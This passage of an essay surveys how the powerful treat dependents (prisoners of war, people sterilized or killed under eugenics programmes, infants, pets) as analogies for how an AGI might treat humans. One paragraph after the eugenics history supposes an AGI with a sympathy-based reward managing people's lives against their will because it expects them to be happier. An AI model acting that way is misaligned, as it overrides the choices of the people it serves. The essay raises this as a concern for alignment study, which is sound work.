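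Neither government let the dispute escalate to killing prisoners. Canada, which held many of the Germans, was reluctant to shackle them, and prisoners at one Canadian camp barricaded themselves in and fought the guards. Britain stopped shackling in December 1942. Germany continued until November 1943, but by then its guards often just left the right number of manacles in each room, according to the Prisoners of War Museum's *Prisoners bound as a result of the Dieppe Raid*. An extract in the ICRC's *The Shackling of Prisoners* credits the Red Cross with ending the reprisals. The Red Cross and neutral Switzerland could carry messages and visit camps on both sides, so neither government had to rely on the other's word.

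On 18 October 1942, while the shackling continued, Hitler secretly ordered his forces to kill captured commandos, even those who surrendered. Because of the secrecy, the British did not know about the killings and could not retaliate.

### What the statistics show

Two well-chosen episodes can't show how often fear of retaliation works. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), the political scientist James Morrow rated how well each side in many 20th-century wars followed the rules on prisoners, civilians, chemical weapons and several other issues.

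| Compliance | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 385 | 41% |
| High | 306 | 32% |
| Low | 195 | 21% |
| None | 61 | 6% |

Governments followed the rules on chemical weapons best and those on civilians worst, and their compliance with the rules on prisoners was toward the lower end. Morrow attributes this to the fact that any soldier can shoot a captive, while poison gas can't be used until commanders supply it.

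Morrow also compared the two sides in each war. They had the same level of compliance in 580 of 1,066 cases and differed by more than one level in only 76. If the two sides' conduct were unrelated, only about a third of the cases would match. The similarity fits the theory of retaliation, but an especially bitter war could make both sides behave badly without either copying the other. Morrow used a statistical method meant to isolate one side's influence on the other, and the pattern remained.

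Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) found that reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that ratified were more likely to comply, while ratification made no difference to other governments' compliance. According to the law professor Eric Posner's summary of Morrow's theory in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, governments obey the law when they would lose more from retaliation than they would gain by breaking it.

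Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that governments which had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians. This held even for democracies and when both sides had signed. Their result is about civilians, so it doesn't contradict Morrow's on prisoners. The results may differ because a country fighting abroad can have few civilians within the enemy's reach, but always risks retaliation against its captured soldiers.

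Wallace's *Life and Death in Captivity* examines the treatment of prisoners in 79 wars between states from 1898 to 2003. He rated each captor's abuse as low, medium or high on six violations, including execution, torture and starvation, and used the worst rating as the overall score. The ratings depend on histories of uneven quality, and research assistants who repeated the work agreed about 70% of the time.

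Wallace found that, with other factors held constant, democracies were less than half as likely as other governments to commit the worst abuse. Such abuse was about twice as likely in wars of attrition and three times as likely when the captor wanted to annex the enemy's land. Governments were more than twice as likely to commit it if the enemy severely abused prisoners from their side. Abuse was less common when both sides held prisoners, but this result fell just short of even a lenient threshold for statistical significance. Cultural difference between the enemies had no clear effect, which is some evidence against the idea that contempt for foreigners drives most abuse. But the measure was crude, since Wallace only recorded whether the two countries belonged to the same broad civilization.

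Wallace found many exceptions to this pattern. About a quarter of democracies treated prisoners brutally, and just under a quarter of autocracies treated them well. Japan treated Russian prisoners decently in 1904–05 but starved and beat Allied prisoners forty years later.

### Why Soviet prisoners died

About 2 million Soviet prisoners died in the first eight months after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. German planners meant to feed the army and the home population with Soviet grain, and camp commanders kept prisoners in open fields on starvation rations. In November 1941 the army's quartermaster general, Eduard Wagner, said that prisoners who did not work would have to starve. The SS also searched the camps for Jews and Communist officials and shot them.

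The Soviet Union held few German prisoners in 1941, and Germany expected to win within months. The game predicts abuse under both conditions. But Germany kept killing Soviet prisoners after the Soviets had captured hundreds of thousands of Germans, and more than a million more Soviet prisoners died after February 1942. Hitler did not want German soldiers to surrender, so he had little reason to treat Soviet prisoners better for the sake of captured Germans. Stalin treated his own captured soldiers as traitors, which made him less likely to bargain for them.

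Some German officers objected to the mistreatment of Soviet prisoners. In September 1941 Wilhelm Canaris, the head of military intelligence, warned that it would leave Germany unable to object when the Soviets mistreated captured Germans. The Soviet Union had not ratified the 1929 convention, but Canaris argued that older customary law protected its soldiers. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel answered that such objections belonged to a chivalrous idea of war, and that this war was meant to destroy an ideology. Deaths among Soviet prisoners fell later in 1942, mainly because Germany had run short of workers.

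The treatment of Jewish soldiers helps separate the effects of hatred from those of fear of reprisal. In 1941 the Germans captured about 1,500 Jewish volunteers from Palestine who were serving with the British army in Greece. Most survived the war in ordinary prisoner-of-war camps, while Germany murdered almost every Jewish Soviet soldier it could identify. The volunteers' captors were no less antisemitic, but Britain held German prisoners, both countries had ratified the convention, and Red Cross delegates visited the camps. This protection was limited, and in 1945 the Germans sent about 350 American prisoners, many of them Jewish, to dig tunnels at Berga, where they died or wasted away.

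### Decency without hostages

When Germany surrendered in May 1945, it no longer held any Allied prisoners. The American army reclassified many captured Germans as "disarmed enemy forces", which let it feed them less than the convention required. It kept more than a million men in fenced fields along the Rhine, many of them without tents. The game predicts that treatment would get worse, but not that the decline would stop where it did. Most historians put the deaths in those camps in the thousands, a far smaller share than died in Soviet or Japanese captivity, and the army closed most of the camps within months.

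The American-led coalition captured more than 80,000 Iraqis in the Gulf War of 1991, while Iraq held only a few dozen coalition soldiers and tortured some of them. Wallace rates American treatment of the Iraqi prisoners as good. Fear of retaliation can hardly explain this good treatment. Self-interest may explain part of it, because leaflets promising food and safety encouraged Iraqis to surrender, and the war was too short for the prisoners to cost much.

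The same army behaved worse when its government relaxed the rules. In 2002 the US government decided that the Geneva Conventions did not protect captured al-Qaeda members as prisoners of war, and in 2003 and 2004 American guards beat and sexually humiliated Iraqis at Abu Ghraib prison. Photographs of the abuse caused an outcry in the United States, and courts-martial convicted several of the guards. Public opinion can thus restrain a captor without any threat from the enemy, but only once the public learns of the mistreatment.

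### Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have both ratified the 1949 conventions, and in early 2026 each held about 4,000 of the other's soldiers (Hodunova, 2026). If treaties and the risk of retaliation were enough to protect prisoners, those on both sides should be fairly safe.

OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in Ukraine* (2026) gives the UN human rights office's findings for June to November 2025.

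| | Ukrainians released by Russia | Prisoners held by Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed | 187 | 137 |
| Described torture or ill-treatment | 185 (99%) | 77 (56%) |
| Typical abuse | Severe beatings, electric shocks, suffocation, hunger | Blows with fists or plastic sticks |
| Where it happened | Throughout captivity | Mostly before reaching official camps |

The interviews aren't strictly comparable, because the Ukrainians were free when they spoke, while the others were still in Ukrainian custody and may have held back. Russia denies the allegations, according to The Straits Times' *Ukrainian prisoners recount torture, sexual abuse while in Russian detention* (2026), but it has refused to let UN monitors into the territory it occupies.

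Executions show a similar gap. By June 2026 the UN had verified that Russian forces had killed 129 captured or otherwise defenseless Ukrainian soldiers since February 2022, according to OHCHR's *UN report details increase in civilian deaths amid systematic strikes* (2026). The January report put the number killed by Ukrainian forces at 30, most of them in 2022 and early 2023. Killings by Russian forces rose again in late 2025.

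Russia is an autocracy fighting a war of attrition to annex territory, and Wallace links all three features to abuse. Its government also does little to stop its guards from abusing prisoners. *Russia tries Ukrainian prisoners in its courts as terrorists* (Stanovych, 2026) quotes Mariana Katzarova, the UN's special rapporteur on Russia, as saying that torturing Ukrainian prisoners can even help a career. Ukraine has opened criminal investigations into abuse at one unofficial site, though by late 2025 it had identified no suspects.

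Ukraine may be more restrained than Russia partly out of self-interest, because it depends on European governments whose voters would object to torture. Whatever the reason, Russia can expect Ukraine not to copy its methods, so mistreating Ukrainians puts few Russian prisoners at extra risk.

Prisoner exchanges seem to have done more to protect prisoners than the threat of retaliation. Ukraine recovered 2,080 service members in ten exchanges in 2025. Some released men told the UN that conditions had improved between March and May that year, and attributed this to preparations for the exchanges. Several people interviewed for OHCHR's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026) also described a gradual improvement since late 2024. A captor who wants his own men back has a reason to keep prisoners alive and presentable, but guards beat some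 of the Ukrainians until shortly before their release.

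## Eugenics and the institutions for disabled people

The doctors and reformers who ran America's institutions for people with intellectual disabilities believed they were helping the people they confined, whereas guards in a prison camp know they are holding enemies. Many said that sterilizing these people helped them too. The patients had almost no power to retaliate or bargain. The institutions got unpaid labor from them, and taxpayers got cheaper care, but few of the people in charge grew rich.

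### From schools to asylums

In early America, people with intellectual disabilities mostly lived with their families, in poorhouses or in jail. *The Origin and Nature of Our Institutional Models* (Wolfensberger, 1969) reports that as late as about 1820, towns handed some of them over to whoever would keep them for the least public money. Meanwhile, educators were finding that such people could learn. Walter Fernald's *History of the Treatment of the Feeble-Minded* (1893) dates the first recorded attempt to teach them, by the French doctor Jean Itard, to about 1800.

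Samuel Gridley Howe, who ran a school for blind children in Boston, served on a commission that Massachusetts appointed to count its "idiots", then a medical term, and find out whether anything could be done for them. In 1848 he argued that the state owed them an education, as it did its other children, and that providing it was not charity. The legislature paid for an experimental school with ten pupils.

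Howe and his colleagues hoped to teach children to walk, speak, eat tidily and do useful work, then send them home, though they did not expect to cure anyone. Howe insisted that the school "should not be converted into an establishment for incurables". The early schools had some success, partly because they turned away the most disabled children. By 1888 Kentucky's school had discharged as self-supporting about 19% of the people it had admitted. Isaac Kerlin, who ran Pennsylvania's institution, estimated that 10 to 20% of those trained in institutions could earn a living and that another 30 to 40% went back to their families needing less care.

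Wolfensberger thinks the schools seemed to fail because the public had expected cures. Many pupils also had no home to return to, and some families begged the schools to keep them. From about 1870, superintendents stopped presenting their institutions as schools and began offering lifelong shelter. In 1883 the governor of Massachusetts, Benjamin Butler, said that a well-fed idiot was a happy creature and that one "awakened to his condition is a miserable one". Howe had turned against large institutions long before, according to Shadows of Pineland, a history of an institution in Maine. That institution began with plans for small, homelike units, but its residents were soon sleeping in crowded dormitories.

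Legislators liked large institutions because they were cheaper per person. In about 1887 Pennsylvania raised the number of residents it would pay for from 400 to 500 and cut the yearly allowance for each from $200 to $175, so it housed 25% more people for about 9% more money. Superintendents bought farmland, often an acre per resident, and reasoned that since an ordinary worker supported about three people, a resident who was a third as productive could support himself. Kerlin wrote in 1885 that work was for the good of the child, but a year later he recommended it as a way to reduce public spending. Eventually the institutions could not run without the unpaid work of their most capable residents, who were also the most able to live outside.

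### The fear of heredity

Between about 1900 and 1915, superintendents came to see the people they had pitied as a threat. Under new intelligence tests, many more people counted as "feeble-minded", and studies of families seemed to show that the condition passed from parent to child and caused crime, prostitution and poverty. The best-known study, Henry Goddard's *The Kallikak Family* (1912), relied on assistants who classified many relatives, including some long dead, after a brief visit or from hearsay. Fernald, who ran the institution Howe had founded, called the feeble-minded "a parasitic, predatory class". Wolfensberger points out that people who blamed poverty on heredity did not have to feel responsible for slums.

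Eugenics was the movement to improve the population by controlling who had children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Supporters of eugenics in the institutions considered banning marriage, but found that this did not stop people having children. They also considered locking up everyone of childbearing age whom they called feeble-minded, but legislatures would not pay for it. Sterilization was cheaper, and Martin Barr, a doctor who led the superintendents' national association, recommended it in 1902 as a way to give patients "greater liberty, therefore, greater happiness". Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and other states followed, but for years surgeons outside California operated on few people. Families objected, and several courts struck the laws down.

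### Carrie Buck

Albert Priddy, superintendent of the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, began sterilizing women in 1916 without a law that clearly allowed it. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) describes what he did to the Mallory family. Police arrested Willie Mallory and her children while her husband George was away working at a sawmill. By her account, the doctor who examined her thought he could not have her committed until a probation officer suggested writing that she was "unable to control her nerves". Priddy sterilized her and one of her daughters. George Mallory wrote to ask "what busneiss did you have opreateding on my wife and daughtr", and the family sued. Priddy replied that Willie had asked for the operation and would probably have died without it.

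Priddy wanted legal protection from such suits. His friend Aubrey Strode, the Colony's lawyer, drafted a sterilization law that Virginia passed in 1924, and they chose 18-year-old Carrie Buck to test it in court. Her foster parents had sent her to the Colony because she was pregnant and unmarried. She later said that their nephew had raped her. Her mother was already a patient there, and a social worker testified that Carrie's seven-month-old baby, Vivian, was "not quite normal".

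Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, was a boyhood friend of Strode's and a former director of the Colony who had approved Priddy's earlier sterilizations. He called no witnesses. He could have produced school records showing that Buck had reached the sixth grade and that a teacher had praised her lessons. During the litigation, he told the Colony's board that the case was in excellent shape to go to the Supreme Court. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead meant to lose.

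In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one against Buck. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a state that can require vaccination can also require sterilization, and wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". He also thought sterilization would benefit patients, because they could then leave the Colony and free their places for others. Priddy had testified that he could find domestic work for about half of the Colony's young women of average intelligence if there were no risk of their becoming pregnant.

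A surgeon sterilized Buck that October, and the Colony then sent her out as a domestic servant. Vivian made her school's honor roll before she died of an infection at eight. Carrie Buck married twice, sang in a church choir and read avidly until her death in 1983. When a reporter asked her in 1980 whether the operation had made her sad, she said yes, because "I wanted to have children", according to WFAE, a North Carolina public radio station.

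### Numbers, and Sweden

Virginia sterilized more than 8,300 people under its law. Lombardo puts the American total at about 60,000, while *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* gives almost 70,000. About 20,000 of the operations took place in California. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* counts 830 people sterilized in that state, most often aged 15 to 19. Patients who agreed to the operation often had little choice. *Racialization and Reproduction* explains that people in California's institutions could not leave until the authorities discharged them. Until 1963, Nebraska released people from its institution only if they were sterilized or otherwise unable to have children.

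Sweden's sterilization programme had support from across its parliament, including the Social Democrats, who were building one of the world's most generous welfare states. A 1934 law let doctors sterilize people they judged unable to consent, and a 1941 law widened the grounds for sterilizing people with their consent. Some reformers argued that if the state helped families raise children, it should also discourage people it considered unfit from having them. Officials could make sterilization a condition of leaving an institution, having an abortion or getting permission to marry. Maria Nordin, whose teachers thought her slow because she could not see the blackboard, signed the sterilization papers in 1943 to get out of a reform school.

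A Swedish government inquiry reported in 2000 that surgeons had carried out about 63,000 sterilizations between 1935 and 1975, more than 90% of them on women. Many were voluntary, but the inquiry estimated that 21,000 people were forcibly sterilized and another 6,000 were pressured into agreeing. The table compares Sweden's programme with others, using each country's population in 1950, or in 1933 for Germany.

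| Country | Years | Sterilized | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907–1970s | About 65,000 | About 43 |
| Sweden, forced or pressured | 1935–1975 | About 27,000 | About 390 |
| Germany | 1934–1945 | About 400,000 | About 600 |
| Japan | 1949–1996 | About 25,000 | About 30 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the American and Japanese totals include some people who agreed to be sterilized. Still, democratic Sweden's rate was closer to Nazi Germany's than to America's. A generous state with a national health system could reach far more people than American institutions did.

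### The T4 killings

Germany's sterilization law of 1933 borrowed from a model law by Harry Laughlin, the American eugenicist who had supplied evidence against Carrie Buck without meeting her. Six years later the Nazi government began killing disabled people.

The lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche had made the case for this in a 1920 book on ending "life unworthy of life". Binding argued that mercy justified killing patients who were dying in pain and wanted to die. He admitted that people with severe intellectual disabilities did not find their lives unbearable, but thought the law should allow their killing too, arguing that they had no will to live and were a burden on their families and society. Hoche called them "mentally dead" and estimated that each one in an institution cost 1,300 marks a year. He also argued that they did not suffer, so pity for them was misplaced.

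Ewald Meltzer, who ran an asylum in Saxony and opposed the book, asked the parents and guardians of his young patients whether they would agree to a painless death for their child. Of the 162 who replied, 119 said yes, at least under some conditions. Several said they would rather not be asked and would prefer to hear that the child had died of an illness.

In October 1939 Hitler signed a note allowing doctors to grant incurable patients a "mercy death". The programme later became known as T4, after its Berlin address, Tiergartenstrasse 4. Institutions filled in a form for each patient, giving diagnosis, race and ability to work. Doctors who had never met the patients decided from the forms who would die. Some directors did not know what the forms were for and understated the abilities of useful workers in order to keep them, which condemned those workers to death. T4's staff gassed patients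 in six killing centres and sent their families false causes of death. A T4 statistician calculated that killing 70,273 people would save about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years.

The killings could not stay secret because too many families received implausible letters. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced them as murder from his pulpit. He had known of them for about a year, while the bishops protested in private. He warned his listeners that if the state could kill unproductive people, it could kill wounded soldiers and, one day, them. Copies of the sermon spread across Germany. Nazi officials discussed hanging him, but feared losing the region's support for the war.

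Hitler halted the gassing on 24 August. Historians disagree about how much Galen's sermon mattered, since T4 had already reached its target of about 70,000 deaths. After the halt, doctors and nurses continued to murder patients by drug overdose and starvation, and T4 staff went on to run death camps in Poland, where they murdered Jews. An estimated 200,000 or more disabled people were killed. In Kaufbeuren, staff killed a four-year-old boy, Richard Jenne, three weeks after Germany surrendered.

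### False beliefs, money and consent

Bad science was only part of the cause, and some people dropped their false beliefs when they saw better evidence. In 1919 Fernald published a follow-up of people who had left his institution, found many of them living harmlessly in their communities, and softened his views. Superintendents had been slow to learn this because, as Wolfensberger notes, they had stopped releasing people they expected to fail.

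But correct genetics did not settle the argument. In 1917 the British geneticist Reginald Punnett assumed that feeble-mindedness came from a single recessive gene, which favored the eugenicists' case. Only people with two copies of such a gene are affected. If one person in 100 is affected, about 18 in 100 are healthy carriers, and they hold 90% of the copies. Even if no affected person ever had children, cutting the rate to one in 1,000 would take about 22 generations. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a supporter of eugenics, accepted the arithmetic but answered that the rate would fall by about 17% in the first generation alone, which he thought well worth having. Most American sterilizations came after this exchange.

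Money explains why institutions grew so large and why T4 assessed patients' ability to work. It does not fully explain eugenics, since Sweden continued its sterilisation programme while it was growing rich.

Even with accurate beliefs and enough money, a doctor could still decide that a patient would be better off without children. Similarly, Lombardo argues that a good lawyer might have saved Buck by showing that she was not feeble-minded, but that argument would not have helped women who were. They needed a right to refuse sterilization. Some people cannot understand that decision, so someone else has to make it, but Meltzer's survey shows that relatives are not always a safe choice.

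An AGI with Byrnes's Sympathy Reward could know people well, wish them no harm and still manage their lives against their will because it expected them to be happier that way. The reward responds to how people seem to feel rather than to what they have chosen. Approval Reward would help only if the AGI wanted the approval of the people it had power over. The superintendents praised one another's benevolence at conferences, but that approval did not protect the people in their institutions.

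### How the institutions closed

The number of people in US state institutions for intellectual disability peaked at about 195,000 in 1967 and has since fallen below 20,000. Public exposure alone did not cause the decline. Senator Robert Kennedy visited Willowbrook, an overcrowded institution on New York's Staten Island, in 1965 and compared it to a snake pit, but little changed. Researchers there had been deliberately infecting children with hepatitis since the 1950s. The parents had signed consent forms, and the researchers argued that the children would catch it anyway.

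In January 1972 a dismissed doctor, Michael Wilkins, gave the television reporter Geraldo Rivera a key to one of Willowbrook's buildings. Viewers saw naked children lying on the floor in the dark, and Wilkins said staff had only a few minutes to feed each child. This time parents could go to court. Parents' groups had formed a national association in 1950, and a few months before the broadcast, Pennsylvania's association had won disabled children the right to a public education. Residents' parents sued, and in 1975 New York agreed to move most residents into small homes in the community. The state closed Willowbrook in 1987. Federal money, which had mostly paid for care inside institutions, began to pay for care outside them in the 1980s.

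But some parents fought to keep institutions open because they feared that community care would be worse or would not last. Disabled people themselves had also begun to organise. In 1972 Ed Roberts, who was paralysed from the neck down, and other activists founded a centre in Berkeley, California, where disabled people ran their own services. In 1974 people with intellectual disabilities in Oregon, some of them former residents of a state institution, formed the self-advocacy group People First. The wider movement later adopted the slogan "nothing about us without us" to demand that disabled people have a say in decisions about them. Howe was generous, but he had not thought to give them that say.

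### Current law and redress

In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the US Supreme Court ruled that keeping people in institutions without good reason can be illegal discrimination. Two women in Georgia had sued because they were still in a psychiatric unit long after their doctors thought they could leave. The UN's disability convention of 2006 goes further by recognising disabled people's right to make legal decisions, with support if they need it, and to keep their fertility. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

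The Supreme Court has never overturned *Buck v. Bell*, and a 2022 count by the National Women's Law Center found that 31 states still allowed the sterilization of some disabled people without their consent, usually with a judge's approval. Federal rules have restricted the use of federal money for sterilization since the 1970s, when there was an outcry over the sterilization of two Black sisters in Alabama, aged 12 and 14. Their mother could not read the form she marked and thought it was for contraceptive injections. Abuse continued in places with little oversight. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* describes a report that California's prisons had sterilized at least 144 women without proper consent between 2005 and 2012. One of the doctors defended the expense as small "compared to what you save in welfare".

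Sweden began paying victims of forced sterilization 175,000 kronor each in 1999. North Carolina, Virginia and California have since set up their own schemes, though most of the victims had died by then.

Japan's parliament unanimously passed a Eugenic Protection Law in 1948 to prevent the birth of "inferior" children, and kept its eugenic provisions until 1996. Doctors performed 24,993 sterilizations, some with the patient's consent, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's report on the compensation law. Officials and doctors deceived many patients or told them nothing, according to the Children and Families Agency's *An Apology and a Request from the State*, and about 59,000 women had abortions under the same policy.

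On 3 July 2024 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the law had been unconstitutional from the start. The government had argued that the victims had sued too late, and the court called this defence an abuse of its rights, according to the health ministry's timeline of the law. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida apologised to the plaintiffs two weeks later. In October parliament passed a compensation law and acknowledged in its preamble that victims had lost the chance to decide for themselves whether to have children (Children and Families Agency notice to prefectures, 2024). The compensation is 15 million yen for each person sterilized and 5 million for their spouse, with smaller payments for forced abortions.

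Few victims have claimed compensation. By the end of September 2026 the government had approved 933 payments for people's own sterilizations, fewer than one for every 25 operations, according to *Panel Approves 23 of 49 Claims* (Akinai, 2026). Many victims are dead, though their families can claim in their place, and others may never have learned that they were sterilized. Few hospital records survive, so a panel accepts testimony unless it is clearly unreasonable. The deadline for claims is January 2030.

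## Care for infants, disabled people and pets

Care for dependents is the best everyday evidence that the strong can serve the weak without getting anything in return. Even when American institutions for people with intellectual disabilities were at their largest, most of these people lived with their families, who fed, washed and taught them without pay. Parents do the same for infants, and pet owners for animals. An infant or a cat can't force anyone to do this, and few dependents ever repay the care they receive.

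The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work a day, equivalent to two billion people working eight hours each. That figure includes cooking and cleaning for healthy adults, and women do about three-quarters of the work. AARP, an American organisation for older people, estimated that Americans gave 36 billion hours of unpaid care to adults who needed help in 2021, worth about $600 billion. Americans spent about $152 billion on their pets in 2024, according to the pet industry's trade association.

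Parents evolved instincts to care for their children because those who neglected them left fewer descendants. But someone who sits up with a sick baby is usually thinking about the baby, not about descendants. Adoptive parents and cat owners show that the same concern can extend beyond genetic relatives, and even to other species.

### What makes adults care

In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a set of features, which he called the baby schema, makes adults want to look after whatever has them. He listed a large head, a domed forehead, big eyes set low in the face, short thick limbs, a rounded body, soft skin and chubby cheeks, and later added clumsy movement. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) points out that he relied on his own impressions rather than measurements.

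Melanie Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of infants to give some of them wider faces, larger foreheads and eyes, and smaller noses and mouths. Viewers rated these babies as cuter and said they were more motivated to look after them. In brain scans, one group found that the altered faces produced more activity in a reward area of childless women's brains, while another group found no difference in mothers.

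The response extends to other species. Children look longer at dogs and cats with more babyish faces, and people find babyish features cute even in cars. *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* describes an experiment on adaptation, the way looking at one kind of face for a while changes how the next face appears. The effect carried over between puppies and human babies, which suggests that people judge both by some of the same features.

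Cuteness also makes care uneven. Kawaguchi and Waller cite research in which mothers of more attractive infants played with them more affectionately, while mothers of less attractive infants spent more of their time on routine care. Adults can be less drawn to infants whose faces show signs of low weight, premature birth or a disorder, although this may depend on how much the adults can spare.

Hormones and contact with infants also prompt care. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid or attack pups, but most start to lick and gather them after about a week with them. In 1972 Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt pumped blood from rats that had just given birth into rats that had not, and the recipients began mothering within about a day. Human care depends less on the hormones of pregnancy, as adoption shows. Lee Gettler and colleagues followed 624 men in the Philippines and found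 in 2011 that testosterone fell sharply in those who became fathers. Fathers who spent at least three hours a day on childcare had the lowest levels.

### Many carers

The American anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues in *Mothers and Others* (2009) that human mothers never raised children alone. A child needs about 13 million calories to reach independence, far more than a foraging mother could supply while also feeding herself. Chimpanzee mothers refuse to let others hold their babies for the first months after birth. Among the Efe, foragers in the Congo, an average of 14 different people hold a baby in its first days.

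Hrdy thinks this arrangement shaped both babies and adults. Babies who were good at engaging grandmothers, siblings and neighbors got more food, and adults became responsive to babies who weren't their own. Rebecca Sear and Ruth Mace (2008) reviewed studies of 45 populations with little or no modern contraception or medicine, and found that at least one relative besides the mother improved children's chances of survival. Maternal grandmothers usually helped, while fathers made little difference in many places.

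Most of these helpers were relatives, so Hrdy's account doesn't require much concern for strangers. But it explains why people can become attached to a child through contact alone.

### Disabled people in prehistory

The bones of people who lived for years with severe disabilities suggest that others looked after them. The archaeologist Lorna Tilley has collected 38 cases, dating from 1.77 million years ago to the 17th century, according to *Caring for people with disability and human growth*. One of the clearest cases is a young man who lived in Vietnam about 4,000 years ago. He became paralysed from the waist down in adolescence, had little use of his arms, and lived for about another ten years. Other people must have fed, cleaned and moved him.

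*The child who lived* (Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a much older possible case from Cova Negra, a cave in eastern Spain. The evidence is a single piece of bone from around a child's right ear. The inner ear was so malformed that the child would have had severe hearing loss and attacks of disabling vertigo. The researchers concluded that the child was a Neanderthal who probably had Down syndrome and lived to at least age six. They argued that the mother would have needed help from others, who could expect nothing back from the child.

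The shape of the inner ear gave a 94% probability that the child was a Neanderthal, and the hearing loss is also fairly certain. The age is less certain, because the researchers estimated it from how the bone develops in modern children. They had no DNA, and identified Down syndrome by ruling out five other conditions that cause similar malformations. The bone came from a disturbed layer that nobody has dated.

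If the diagnosis is right, the child's survival was remarkable. *Cases of trisomy 21 and trisomy 18 among historic and prehistoric individuals* reports a search for chromosome disorders in the DNA of 9,855 ancient people. None of those found to have Down syndrome lived beyond 16 months. Their communities nevertheless buried them with care.

The claim that several Neanderthals helped is harder to establish. Conde-Valverde and colleagues compare the child with a severely disabled wild chimpanzee that lived for 23 months. Its older sister helped their mother care for it, and it died after the sister stopped. The comparison makes it plausible that the Neanderthal mother had help, but she might have managed alone. Critics, including the anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler, have long argued that signs of survival in a skeleton don't prove compassion, since people can keep someone alive and still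 treat them badly. Any helpers may also have expected a child of six to become useful later.

The Vietnamese case is better evidence of long-term care, because the man's paralysis leaves far less doubt that he needed help. But neither case shows how common such care was. Children who got no help usually died too young for their bones to show it.

Tilley also doubts that biology explains this care, and thinks social learning explains it equally well or better. If so, an AGI with human instincts might not show the same care without something like the culture that teaches it to humans.

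### When parents give up a child

Parental care has often failed when food or help ran short. In *Mother Nature* (1999), Hrdy argues that a human mother's commitment to a newborn depends partly on how much support she expects. Human mothers sometimes abandon their newborns, which ape mothers almost never do. In 1984, Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found infanticide mentioned in the ethnographic records of 39 out of 60 societies. The records gave reasons for 35 of these societies, and in 21 of them the reasons included the baby being deformed or very ill. Other common reasons were twins, a birth too soon after the last, and the mother having no man to support her.

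European parents who did not kill unwanted babies often left them at foundling homes. Two-thirds of the roughly 15,000 babies left at the Innocenti hospital in Florence between 1755 and 1773 died before their first birthday. Some parents probably hoped the hospital would give their child a better chance, but others must have known the risk.

The American anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes gave the most disputed account of such choices in *Death Without Weeping* (1992). She worked in a shantytown in north-east Brazil in the 1960s and returned to study it in the 1980s. The average woman there had been through 9.5 pregnancies, 3.5 child deaths and 1.5 stillbirths. Scheper-Hughes reported that mothers held back their affection until a baby seemed likely to live. They thought some weak babies wanted to die, gave them less food and medicine, and did not weep at their funerals. She once insisted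 on feeding a starving boy whose mother had given up on him. He survived, and he and his mother became devoted to each other.

Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun, who also worked in north-east Brazil, rejected this interpretation in 1988, after Scheper-Hughes had published her early findings. They argued that mothers grieved deeply but hid it, partly because they believed that tears would wet the wings of a dead child on its way to heaven. They also described mothers who went to great lengths to get treatment for their children, but whose clinics turned them away or treated the children too late, which an outsider could mistake for indifference.

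The two sides disagree about what the mothers felt, which is hard to settle from their behavior at funerals. Both blame poverty for most of the deaths. By 2013, when Scheper-Hughes wrote about the shantytown again, child deaths had become rare after Brazil improved its water, health care and payments to poor families. Women were having far fewer children and becoming attached to them from birth. Greater wealth and security seem to have strengthened care for these children, whereas richer people have generally bought more meat.

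### Pets

Pet owners usually control when their animals eat, go out and mate. Most American owners have their dogs and cats sterilized, which prevents unwanted litters but also spares owners trouble. About 5.8 million dogs and cats entered American shelters in 2024, and staff killed about 607,000 of them, according to the data group Shelter Animals Count. Some were too sick to save, but others were healthy animals that nobody wanted. The ASPCA, an animal welfare group, estimates that shelters killed about 2.6 million in 2011. Shelters have since reduced the number through sterilization, adoption campaigns and returning lost animals to their owners.

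Affection can cause suffering. Breeders have given pugs and French bulldogs flat faces and large eyes, much like Lorenz's baby schema, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe. Rowena Packer and colleagues (2012) examined dogs at a British veterinary hospital and found 31 with an airway disorder linked to flat faces, but the owners of 18 said their dog had no breathing problem. These owners probably loved their dogs, but they took snorting and gasping to be normal for the breed and, in Byrnes's terms, sincerely thought the sufferer was content.

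### Why a dog and not a pig

Pigs can learn to move a cursor with a joystick and use a mirror to find hidden food. Few experiments compare them directly with dogs, but no evidence suggests a difference in ability that could justify buying medical insurance for dogs while confining pigs in gestation crates.

A dog can hunt, guard and keep someone company while alive, whereas people have mostly wanted pigs for their meat. Denying pigs' minds may therefore help people live with the meat paradox. Dogs have also adapted to living with people. In a 2013 study, Bridget Waller and colleagues filmed 27 shelter dogs and counted how often each raised its inner eyebrows, which makes the eyes look larger and more childlike. Dogs that did this more found homes sooner. Piglets have babyish faces too, but most people who buy pork never see them.

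The division between pets and livestock isn't fixed. South Koreans farmed hundreds of thousands of dogs a year for meat, but opposition grew as more of them kept dogs at home. In January 2024 parliament voted to ban the trade from February 2027. People who keep pigs as pets can become very fond of them too. An animal's place in human life seems to matter more than its abilities, which is a poor precedent for people who hope that a far more intelligent AGI would respect them for their intelligence.

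### Hinton's maternal instincts

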